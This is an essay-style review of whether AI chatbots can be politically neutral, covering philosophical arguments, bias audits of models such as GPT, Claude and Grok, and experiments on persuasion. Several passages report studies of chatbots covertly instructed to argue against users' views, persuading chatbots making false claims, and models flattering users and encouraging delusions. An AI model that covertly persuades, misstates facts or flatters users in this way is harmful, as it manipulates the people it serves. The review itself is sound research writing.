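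The first two premises are well supported, and even Sterkenburg accepts the second in practice. The third premise is weak because a system can reflect its designers' values without favouring a political party. The designers of the 1989 program for reading zip codes valued saving computing time, which did not help any party. A company that trains its chatbot not to help people poison their neighbours makes a moral judgment, but no party opposes it.

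Some values favour a side. A developer who requires a great deal of evidence before a chatbot calls a pesticide safe will please the parent who lives beside the field more than the farmer. Both care about health and about making a living, but they rank the two differently. Defenders of a model who say that everybody shares its values therefore also need to show that people would accept its ranking of those values.

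A rule with no connection to a dispute can also help one side by accident. Suppose a developer thinks a wrong assertion is nine times as bad as an unnecessary hedge. By the rule for accepting a claim, the chatbot should assert something only when its probability is above 0.9, and otherwise say the evidence is uncertain. In the high street example, if closing the street has a 0.92 probability of hurting the shops and a 0.85 probability of reducing asthma attacks, the chatbot would assert the harm to the shops but call the evidence for the health benefit uncertain.

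| Threshold | "Shops will lose trade" | "Asthma attacks will fall" | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Asserted | Asserted | Neither, on this measure |
| 0.90 | Asserted | Called uncertain | Opponents of closing the street |
| 0.95 | Called uncertain | Called uncertain | Neither, on this measure |

The developer set the threshold at 0.9 without having heard of the town, and the chatbot applies it to both claims. The chatbot is neutral in aim and treatment but not in effect. The threshold reflects a dislike of false statements, which both sides probably share.

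Reporting both probabilities, as Jeffrey's laboratory did, would avoid this problem, although someone would still have to choose the studies behind them.

Conversely, a critic who saw only the answers at 0.9 might wrongly conclude that the developer was on the shopkeepers' side. A lopsided answer does not prove that anyone had a partisan aim, just as the gap in COMPAS's error rates did not prove that anyone wanted it.

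The third premise should therefore be only that a system that depends on non-epistemic values *may* favour one side. The revised argument shows that a developer cannot cite the absence of values as proof of neutrality, but it no longer shows that neutral AI is impossible. The weaker conclusion is still useful, because people often call algorithms neutral on the grounds that they are free of values.

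### No midpoint, and no neutral silence

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible, but on other grounds, which come mostly from political philosophy. They take political neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

One argument is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderates between left and right also have a position. If the chatbot tells the town to close the street on Saturdays only, it is backing a third proposal, which both campaigns may oppose. Weber made the same complaint about scholars who present the "middle way" as the scientific one.

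This is a good argument against a chatbot that recommends compromises, but it is much less effective against one that describes the proposals without recommending any. Fisher and colleagues would say that even describing them this way takes a position, because neutrality is based on values such as tolerance and civility. That is true, but the objection only matters to people who reject those values.

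In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, a user asks for information about ISIS, the jihadist group. OpenAI (2025) recommends an answer that it labels "factual and discouraging". That answer is not neutral between ISIS and its victims, but very few users would call it partisan, because people on all sides of ordinary politics oppose mass killing. The reply that widely shared values are not partisan therefore works well here.

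It works less well for another example in the same document. A user wants a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, and OpenAI recommends that the model write it. The suggested paragraph cites major medical bodies on the practice's lack of scientific support and its links with depression, and recommends compassionate care instead. The medical claims are a matter of accuracy, but some religious conservatives would dispute the moral tone. To decide whether this is neutral, we would have to know whether the model should also help someone who wants to argue the opposite. OpenAI explains that people may criticise pseudo-scientific practices, which suggests that it does not see the two requests as equivalent. That judgment is defensible, but it depends on values as well as evidence.

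Fisher and colleagues also argue that a model cannot achieve neutrality by saying nothing, because inaction favours the stronger side. They cite the claim that a country's neutrality in a war often benefits the stronger nation. Suppose the shopkeepers in the town can afford leaflets and the parents of children with asthma cannot. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the vote leaves the shopkeepers with their advantage.

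Whether the refusal favours the shopkeepers depends on what we compare it with. It changes nothing compared with having no chatbot in the town, but it leaves the parents worse off than a chatbot that would have explained the medical evidence to anyone who asked. The second comparison becomes more reasonable as more people rely on chatbots instead of newspapers or librarians. So refusing to answer is not automatically neutral, but it does not always favour the stronger side either. It can even hurt that side if most of the people who would have asked were its supporters.

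Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can check whether a system is neutral, because we cannot see a decision-maker's true intentions or be sure what the consequences of an answer will be. This makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken the order's ban on *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments. Vought's requests for documents help a little, because an instruction to favour one party would be strong evidence of intent, but a company that wanted to mislead the government would leave that instruction out of the system prompt it discloses. Still, a company may be able to keep a promise of neutrality even if others cannot easily check it.

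Treatment is easier to check than aim or effect, because a tester can ask for a leaflet for each side and compare the two. But language models complicate the check by giving different answers to the same question. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers about the high street lean a little towards closing it and half lean equally far the other way. Fisher and colleagues would call it neutral on average, and its developer could truthfully report an average slant of zero, but each resident who asks once gets a slanted answer.

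Fisher and colleagues' technical argument is that the people who assemble the training data and rate the answers have biases. This is probably why no current model is perfectly neutral. But they accept that recent methods have reduced particular biases, so the argument is about how hard the problem is at present. They use Raz's remark about degrees to recommend approximations to neutrality, and propose eight techniques for getting closer to it.

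### Which promises the arguments defeat

The arguments defeat any claim that a useful chatbot contains no value judgments, but none of the US texts makes that claim, and OpenAI explicitly rejects it. The arguments also defeat a general promise of neutral effect, because accurate answers help whichever side the evidence supports. If OpenAI meant that ChatGPT would never leave any political side worse off, it cannot keep that promise while ChatGPT gives accurate answers. The goal is realistic if OpenAI meant only that ChatGPT should not volunteer political opinions or give one-sided accounts of contested topics.

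The arguments don't defeat promises of neutral treatment, but they qualify them. A company can apply the same rules to both sides, and can get closer to doing so over time, but it first has to decide which questions have two sides. Most people would want equally good leaflets for and against closing the high street, but fewer would want them for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, since that would be false balance. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so equal treatment may mean including worse information.

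Written rules leave room for interpretation here too. OpenAI concedes that people could interpret its instruction to help with requests from "any point on the opinion spectrum" in many ways, and so rank the same answers differently. Anthropic's constitution calls for the best case for *most* viewpoints, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. A company that promises even-handedness ought to say how it makes these decisions. Otherwise, two companies can make the same promise and treat the same request differently.

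Promises of accuracy need a similar qualification because of inductive risk. The US order requires models to express uncertainty, but Trump did not specify a threshold. One vendor could have its model hedge claims with a probability below 0.8, another could set the cutoff at 0.95, and both could say that they comply. GSA's "reasonable efforts" is a better standard in this respect, since no threshold is perfect and a contractor can comply without finding one. xAI's "maximally truth-seeking" has the same problem as the order, because it could describe a model that asserts a lot and is sometimes wrong, or one that asserts little and leaves out many truths.

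The philosophers' arguments do little to undermine promises of neutral aim. A company that has made hundreds of value judgments can still refrain from trying to help one party. Even if all the arguments are sound, OpenAI can keep its pledge about system messages, and developers can obey the order's ban on deliberate partisan judgments. But they cannot treat doing so as proof of the other kinds of neutrality.

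It can also be hard to distinguish intending a result from merely expecting it. Suppose the developer with the 0.9 threshold learns about the town's vote, sees that the rule helps the shopkeepers, and keeps it. The developer still has not aimed at that result. But if this happens in one dispute after another, always benefits the same side, and the developer never looks for a fairer rule, it becomes hard to believe that the developer's aim is neutral.

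Developers can also keep promises of disclosure, within limits. The order lets a developer encode a partisan judgment if users can easily discover it, but developers, like scientists, cannot disclose what they have not noticed. A model might have absorbed the assumption that streets are for cars from millions of pages whose authors never questioned it. That assumption would not appear in any system prompt, and it would not break the order's ban either, because nobody put it in the model on purpose.

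## Audits of what language models say

Researchers audit a language model by giving it test questions and measuring its answers. Those who look for political bias usually report a *slant*, which is how far an answer leans towards one side. They measure slant from a stated zero point, and choosing a different zero point can reverse the result.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot how far the government should restrict pesticide spraying near homes, and places the answer at 4 on a scale from 0 (ban it) to 10 (no restrictions). The country's two main parties stand at 3 and 7, so their midpoint is 5. The median member of the public is at 4.5 and the median toxicologist is at 2. The answer's slant is its position minus the position the auditor treats as neutral.

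| Zero point | Its position | Slant of an answer at 4 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two parties | 5 | −1 | Towards restriction |
| Median of the public | 4.5 | −0.5 | Slightly towards restriction |
| Median of the experts | 2 | +2 | Against restriction |

A developer who wanted to remove the slant would have to make the chatbot less strict about spraying if they used either of the first two standards, but stricter if they used the third.

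Choosing the zero point is a value judgment. The party midpoint depends on what politicians do. If the laxer party moved from 7 to 9, the midpoint would rise to 6 and the slant would double to −2, even though the chatbot's answer hadn't changed. The public median differs between countries, and the public can be badly informed. Toxicologists know most about the harm, but their expertise can't settle how much harm to accept in return for cheaper food.

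Auditors have used at least five designs, which differ in where they put the zero, who writes the questions and who marks the answers.

### Political questionnaires

The simplest way to audit a model is to give it a political test written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The result is a point on a chart with an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

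*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a current example, studied how further training can shift a model's politics and used the test as a check because people had written both its questions and its scoring. The researchers gave the model each statement twice, once with the agreeing answers first and once with the disagreeing answers first, in case the order affected its choice. They read off the probability the model gave each lettered answer instead of having it write a reply, averaged the results from the two orders, and submitted the most likely answer for each of the 62 statements to the test's website. The baseline model scored firmly in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, as GPT models had in earlier studies. The researchers also used a German questionnaire to see whether the shift carried over to a country with different parties.

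This procedure gives a score even to a model that would normally explain both sides or decline to answer. Paul Röttger and colleagues criticised the practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Of the 12 articles they found that had used the Political Compass on language models, ten used prompts that pushed the model to choose exactly one of the four answers. In their own tests, models gave different answers when forced to choose, when the wording changed slightly, and when allowed to reply freely.

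Later work partly agrees. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), scores seem to stay stable when a model's text-generation settings change, but they shift with the wording of the prompt and with further training. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires.

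Both sides may be right, because a model's answer to any one statement can be unstable while its total score still tends to lean the same way. But a total score from forced answers is a poor guide to what people read in a chatbot's responses, because few of them ask it to pick one of four options.

The test's publisher chose the 62 statements and decided how far each answer moves the score. A score of zero marks the centre of the publisher's chart, not necessarily the position of any country's average voter. A misplaced zero matters less for a before-and-after comparison like the one in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, because it affects both scores equally.

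### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

People more often ask a chatbot to write something. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models on such requests in the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. The models were versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok.

The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three popular Swedish voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions. The tasks came from IssueBench, a collection that Röttger and other colleagues had based on real requests to chatbots. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea:

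107 proposals × 77 tasks × 3 versions = 24,717 prompts per model,

or 148,302 for all six. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into five groups, from wholly for the proposal (scored +2) through balanced (0) to wholly against it (−2). It put refusals in a separate group, which the researchers left out of the average.

For example, Grok wrote 77 texts in response to the neutral prompts about introducing a third legal gender. Eleven were wholly for it, one mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and three were refusals. Its score was therefore

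(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 ≈ −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from them on migration and crime:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
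| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The researchers compared models with parties by averaging the gap between a model's score and a party's position across the 97 proposals from the voting guides. The centre-left Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were nearest to all six models, but by a small margin. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the centre-right party of the prime minister. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no model significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma concluded that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

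That conclusion is plausible, but the design makes it easier to reach. The voting guides let a party agree or disagree with each proposal, completely or partly, so its position was always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. Suppose one party partly agrees with one proposal and partly disagrees with another, while a second party takes the same sides completely. A model that writes balanced texts on both proposals scores 0 on each, which puts it 1 point from the first party and 2 points from the second. It looks closer to the milder party although it has taken no side. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its distances from the parties may partly measure how strongly each party agrees or disagrees.

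One of the "neutral" prompts asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that follows the instruction will argue for the euro. Such wording may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. It may also explain why the five models other than Grok averaged about +0.8 both for introducing a third legal gender and for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which are politically opposed. Their scores probably reflect both political lean and a tendency to follow the prompt's wording. Grok's answers to those two proposals are harder to explain this way, because they went in opposite directions and both matched the conservative side.

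Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading agreement with a proposal as political support. They set zero at a balance between the arguments for and against a proposal as worded, which treats every proposal as having two comparable sides. They also gave all the proposals equal weight, so free entry to state museums counted as much as leaving NATO. They had not finished checking Gemini 2.5 Flash's sorting against human readers.

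According to Chalmers University of Technology, Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, linked Grok's results to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That would be a natural explanation, but the finished texts alone can't confirm it.

### How OpenAI marks its own answers

Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes its procedure roughly as follows:

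1. OpenAI chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting.
2. It wrote five questions on each topic: an emotionally charged liberal one, a calm liberal one, a neutral one, a calm conservative one and a charged conservative one.
3. It wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity that its Model Spec asks for.
4. One of the models under test, GPT-5 thinking, marked all the answers, including its own.

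The grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several legitimate views exist, and refusing to answer without a good reason. It scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, also scored above zero on the rubric, so zero may not be a realistic target.

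Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This might reflect a real asymmetry in the models, or it might come from the questions. One charged liberal question calls border policy racist and mentions children dying, while its conservative counterpart describes an invasion and calls for the military. Someone had to judge these equally provocative. If the liberal questions were on average a little stronger, they would pull even a perfectly symmetrical model further from objectivity.

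OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses are presumably about recipes, homework or code. A sample in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) suggested that 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate would mean that up to about one in 575 political responses was biased. That rate is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and its own grader.

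### Anthropic's mirrored prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies and another to argue for the Republicans'. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. Anthropic designed the set itself, according to its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether they were equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately checked for refusals and for acknowledgement of opposing views.

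Even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

A Claude grader did not put Anthropic's models first, which is a little reassuring. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with only 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they miss the same things. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders also had some real differences, with GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

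The comparison between companies is less reliable than it looks, because Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt, which told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. GPT-5 scored 89% without a system prompt, and ChatGPT might have scored higher or lower.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, mainly because it was more even-handed with humorous stories and requests for persuasion. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. A Claude model again did the grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a slight improvement over Opus 5.

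In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for three models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, complained in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that it could not find how many prompt pairs were used or who or what graded them. The site wrote 36 pairs of its own and used a judge from outside Anthropic, which found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This test is too small to confirm or refute the 99%, since a model that is even-handed on only 92% of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05).

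Mirrored prompts compare a model's treatment of one side with its treatment of the other, so auditors do not have to locate the political centre. They must still make a value judgment about which requests are opposites that deserve equal answers, as any promise of equal treatment requires. If ten good studies support one side of a dispute and two weak ones support the other, a chatbot that reports this accurately could lose marks for presenting unequal evidence, while one that pads out the weaker side could score higher.

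### Field audits of people's own accounts

All the tests so far used prompts with no conversation history, but many people use chatbots that draw on their earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton University researchers that took such history into account.

Researchers recruited 160 US ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races during the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. Participants told the researchers their party and other political views, but the researchers did not pass these on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's own account. Political scientists on the project had chosen the questions, which covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote.

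The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers with and without memory would differ somewhat by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

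With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's side. Turning memory on or off also changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than repeating the question with memory off did. The researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so the move towards the participant's side was about 0.08 points. An average that small could arise if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest did not move.

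The judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources. They describe all these results as preliminary.

Comparing answers with memory on and off depends much less on where the judge places the neutral point. If a judge mistakes a mildly Democratic answer for a neutral one, and so rates everything half a point too far to the right, the error is the same in both conditions and disappears when we subtract one rating from the other. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the answers without memory were fair.

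The results also don't show whether the change was a fault. A soybean farmer who asks how tariffs have affected the country may get more about farm exports than a factory worker would. Each answer could be accurate and useful to the person who asked, and a judge might still see them as leaning in different directions. It would be worrying if the answers differed mainly because ChatGPT had guessed how the farmer votes. An auditor who averaged the answers given to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would miss the effect, because the two shifts would cancel out.

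### Developer access and the product people use

Researchers usually reach a model through its API, an access point for software developers, because it lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. The Swedish team used the API too. The chatbot on a company's website may have extra instructions, filters and tools.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots flatter users and encourage delusions. They wrote 14 opening messages, on topics such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. They used each message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and on ChatGPT's website, for a total of 56 conversations.

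GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and behaviour was worse on the website. So no simple correction would turn an API result into a result for the website. The results differed even though OpenAI's documentation described the two API versions as the ones to use for evaluating the website's models.

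Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same API version reversed its behaviour within two months. An audit may therefore be out of date by the time people read it, even if the model's name hasn't changed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) raises the same concern about differences between the API and chatbots for benchmark scores in general. Neither study establishes the size of the gap for political questions, but both give a reason to doubt that a slant measured through the API matches what users see.

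### Why audits disagree

The headline findings of different audits suggest that language models are left-wing, centrist, 99% even-handed and inclined to agree with the user. The studies mostly tested different models, but a single model could produce all four results. For example, it might select "agree" on a wealth tax when limited to fixed answers, write a balanced article about the tax when no side is specified, write equally good speeches for and against it on request, and stress its benefits when saved notes show that the user is a nurse in a public hospital.

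| Audit | Who wrote the questions | What scored the answers | What counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | The test's publisher | The publisher's formula | The centre of the publisher's chart |
| Swedish writing tasks | Voting guides, IssueBench and the researchers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Balance on the proposal as worded |
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | None of the five faults |
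| Anthropic's test | Anthropic | A Claude model | Equal treatment of both prompts |
| Princeton field audit | Political scientists on the project | One Anthropic and one OpenAI model | The same user's answers with memory off |

The results also depend on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that when Röttger's team ran a similar test in the United States, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that Sweden is generally further to the left, so text that is left of centre in the United States can be near the middle in Sweden. The number of parties may also contribute. With only two parties, any departure from the midpoint brings a model closer to one of them, while Sweden has several parties near the middle, and a model can fall between them.

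Audits also differ in how closely their questions resemble what people ask. In the sample Anthropic analysed before the midterms, about 0.5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Requests for help with a decision were much more common in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few audits cover those contests, although a voter who has never heard of either judicial candidate may have little information besides the chatbot's answer.

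Better audits can remove some of these disagreements. Auditors can test the product instead of the API, repeat each question, use human judges alongside AI ones, and publish their prompts so that critics can look for lopsided pairs. They can also check factual claims against evidence, since scores for slant or even-handedness do not measure accuracy.

But no audit can settle which zero is right. If the auditor in the pesticide example asked a thousand more questions, they would know the chatbot's average of 4 more precisely, but they still wouldn't know whether to compare it with 5, 4.5 or 2, because that depends on how much weight parties, the public and toxicologists each deserve. The auditor could at least publish the 4 with all three zeros and, like Jeffrey's laboratory, let the reader choose among them.

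## Surveys and experiments with readers and users

Researchers can show people a model's answers and ask which way the answers lean, instead of choosing a zero point. They can also run experiments to test whether a slanted answer changes anyone's mind, which they can't learn from auditing the text alone.

### What readers see as slanted

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare pairs of answers from different models without knowing which model wrote each answer. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics.

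Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger lean than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies rather than seven. Raters perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's models, which they could not, on average, distinguish from neutral.

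One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was no, because human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, a Google model's answer included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. Raters found the neutral answers less slanted and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

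The researchers ran the survey again with models released by late summer 2025. In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality. Grok seemed the most left-wing of all. A year later, the Swedish audit found Grok to the right of its rivals on migration and crime, but that audit used a newer version of Grok, another country's politics and a different zero point.

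Many Democrats also saw a left-wing lean, so complaints about it can't be only Republican resentment. But agreement between the parties is evidence of how balanced an answer seems, not of its accuracy, because both parties can share a mistake. In a survey of 2,414 Americans reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 93% held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. A chatbot that repeated one of these beliefs might seem fairer to people in both parties than one that corrected it.

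Westwood and his colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend more on values than facts, so their ratings don't show how readers would judge an accurate answer to a factual question. Hall told Harrison that the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might itself seem biased. Tone may also make an answer seem less biased. The neutral answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", so raters may have been rewarding a cautious tone.

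### Whether a computer seems more objective than a person

Researchers use the term *machine heuristic* for the assumption that machines are more impartial than people. *When the source is a bot* reports interviews in which a dozen people relied on this assumption when they used Microsoft's Bing Chat. One had never thought of opening the sources Bing Chat listed. None of them showed the assumption when using Google's search engine.

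Experiments that change only the label on a text have found little evidence that calling it AI makes it seem more objective. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no significant difference to how objective, biased or accurate people found the tweet. People who believed more strongly in machine objectivity rated the tweet as more objective, but mostly regardless of the label. A sample of 233 could easily miss a small difference.

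Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, expected people to prefer a supposedly neutral machine to the other side's journalists. They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented social media posts and randomly varied the outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News"), the author and the slant of the story. People trusted news attributed to AI about as little as news from the other party's outlets, and were no keener to read it.

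Other experiments suggest that labeling a text as AI-written can make people trust it less. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues found that people trusted the same information more when it was labeled as human-written. Language models acting as judges also rated the information as more trustworthy under the human label, which is a problem for audits that rely on them. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from AI, but on personal dilemmas they tended to agree more with the judgments AI had actually written.

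How biased an AI seems also depends on who is judging it. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, an experiment with roughly a thousand people, those who trusted AI less thought an AI fact-checker was more biased (a correlation of 0.26). Describing the fact-checker as more accurate made it seem less biased, but that effect was smaller (0.11).

### How far a slanted model moves people

People who say they distrust AI may still change their minds after talking to it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. (Jillian Fisher also led the paper arguing that political neutrality is impossible.) The researchers randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without mentioning any slant. Participants used it to learn about obscure political topics and to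 divide a city's spare funds among four services, in random order.

After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. The chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but differed in emphasis. For example, the conservative one stressed security and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed a more equitable society. This selective emphasis is the same fault as in Hoyningen-Huene's report about the rioters.

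The neutral chatbot, which had refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass test, also moved people in both parties towards supporting the topics that liberals usually favour. One of these was the Lacey Act, a law against trafficking in wildlife. Perhaps people simply liked the law once they knew what it did. If so, a chatbot intended to be neutral still shifted opinion towards one side.

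Hause Lin and colleagues ran larger experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which chatbots argued for a candidate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the change remained a month later. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. They were largest, at more than 10 points, among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

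Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts. Chatbots can therefore treat two sides unequally even when their instructions are equivalent.

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied the effect of a slanted chatbot in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for tasks such as planning trips and looking things up. For eight weeks, some people had a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one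 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the one persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret instructions would make a difference of about 1 percentage point and the persuasive conversation about 21.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people with the slanted chatbot never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one slanted conversation by 51 percentage points, so we can estimate the effect on the people they reached:

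0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably just weak persuasion. People who used the slanted chatbot also noticed something, since they rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

This makes it less likely that a company could quietly swing opinion on one issue by changing a system prompt. But the researchers did not test a model whose training gives it a mild lean on hundreds of subjects, which is closer to what the American raters thought they saw. The Princeton field audit examined ordinary ChatGPT, but it measured slant in the answers, not changes in people's opinions.

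### Whether a warning helps

About half of the people who used Fisher's slanted chatbots noticed the slant, and the chatbots seemed to influence them as much as they influenced those who didn't. People who said they knew more than average about AI were slightly less affected on some questions. Neither comparison was randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and they were also small.

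Later experiments assigned the warnings at random. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested the simplest warning, which states only that AI wrote the text, on short messages about public policies. The sample and the result in the table come from Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*.

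In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had a chatbot argue for a policy. Some people saw only an "AI-generated" label, while others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that AI can be told to persuade and may present information selectively.

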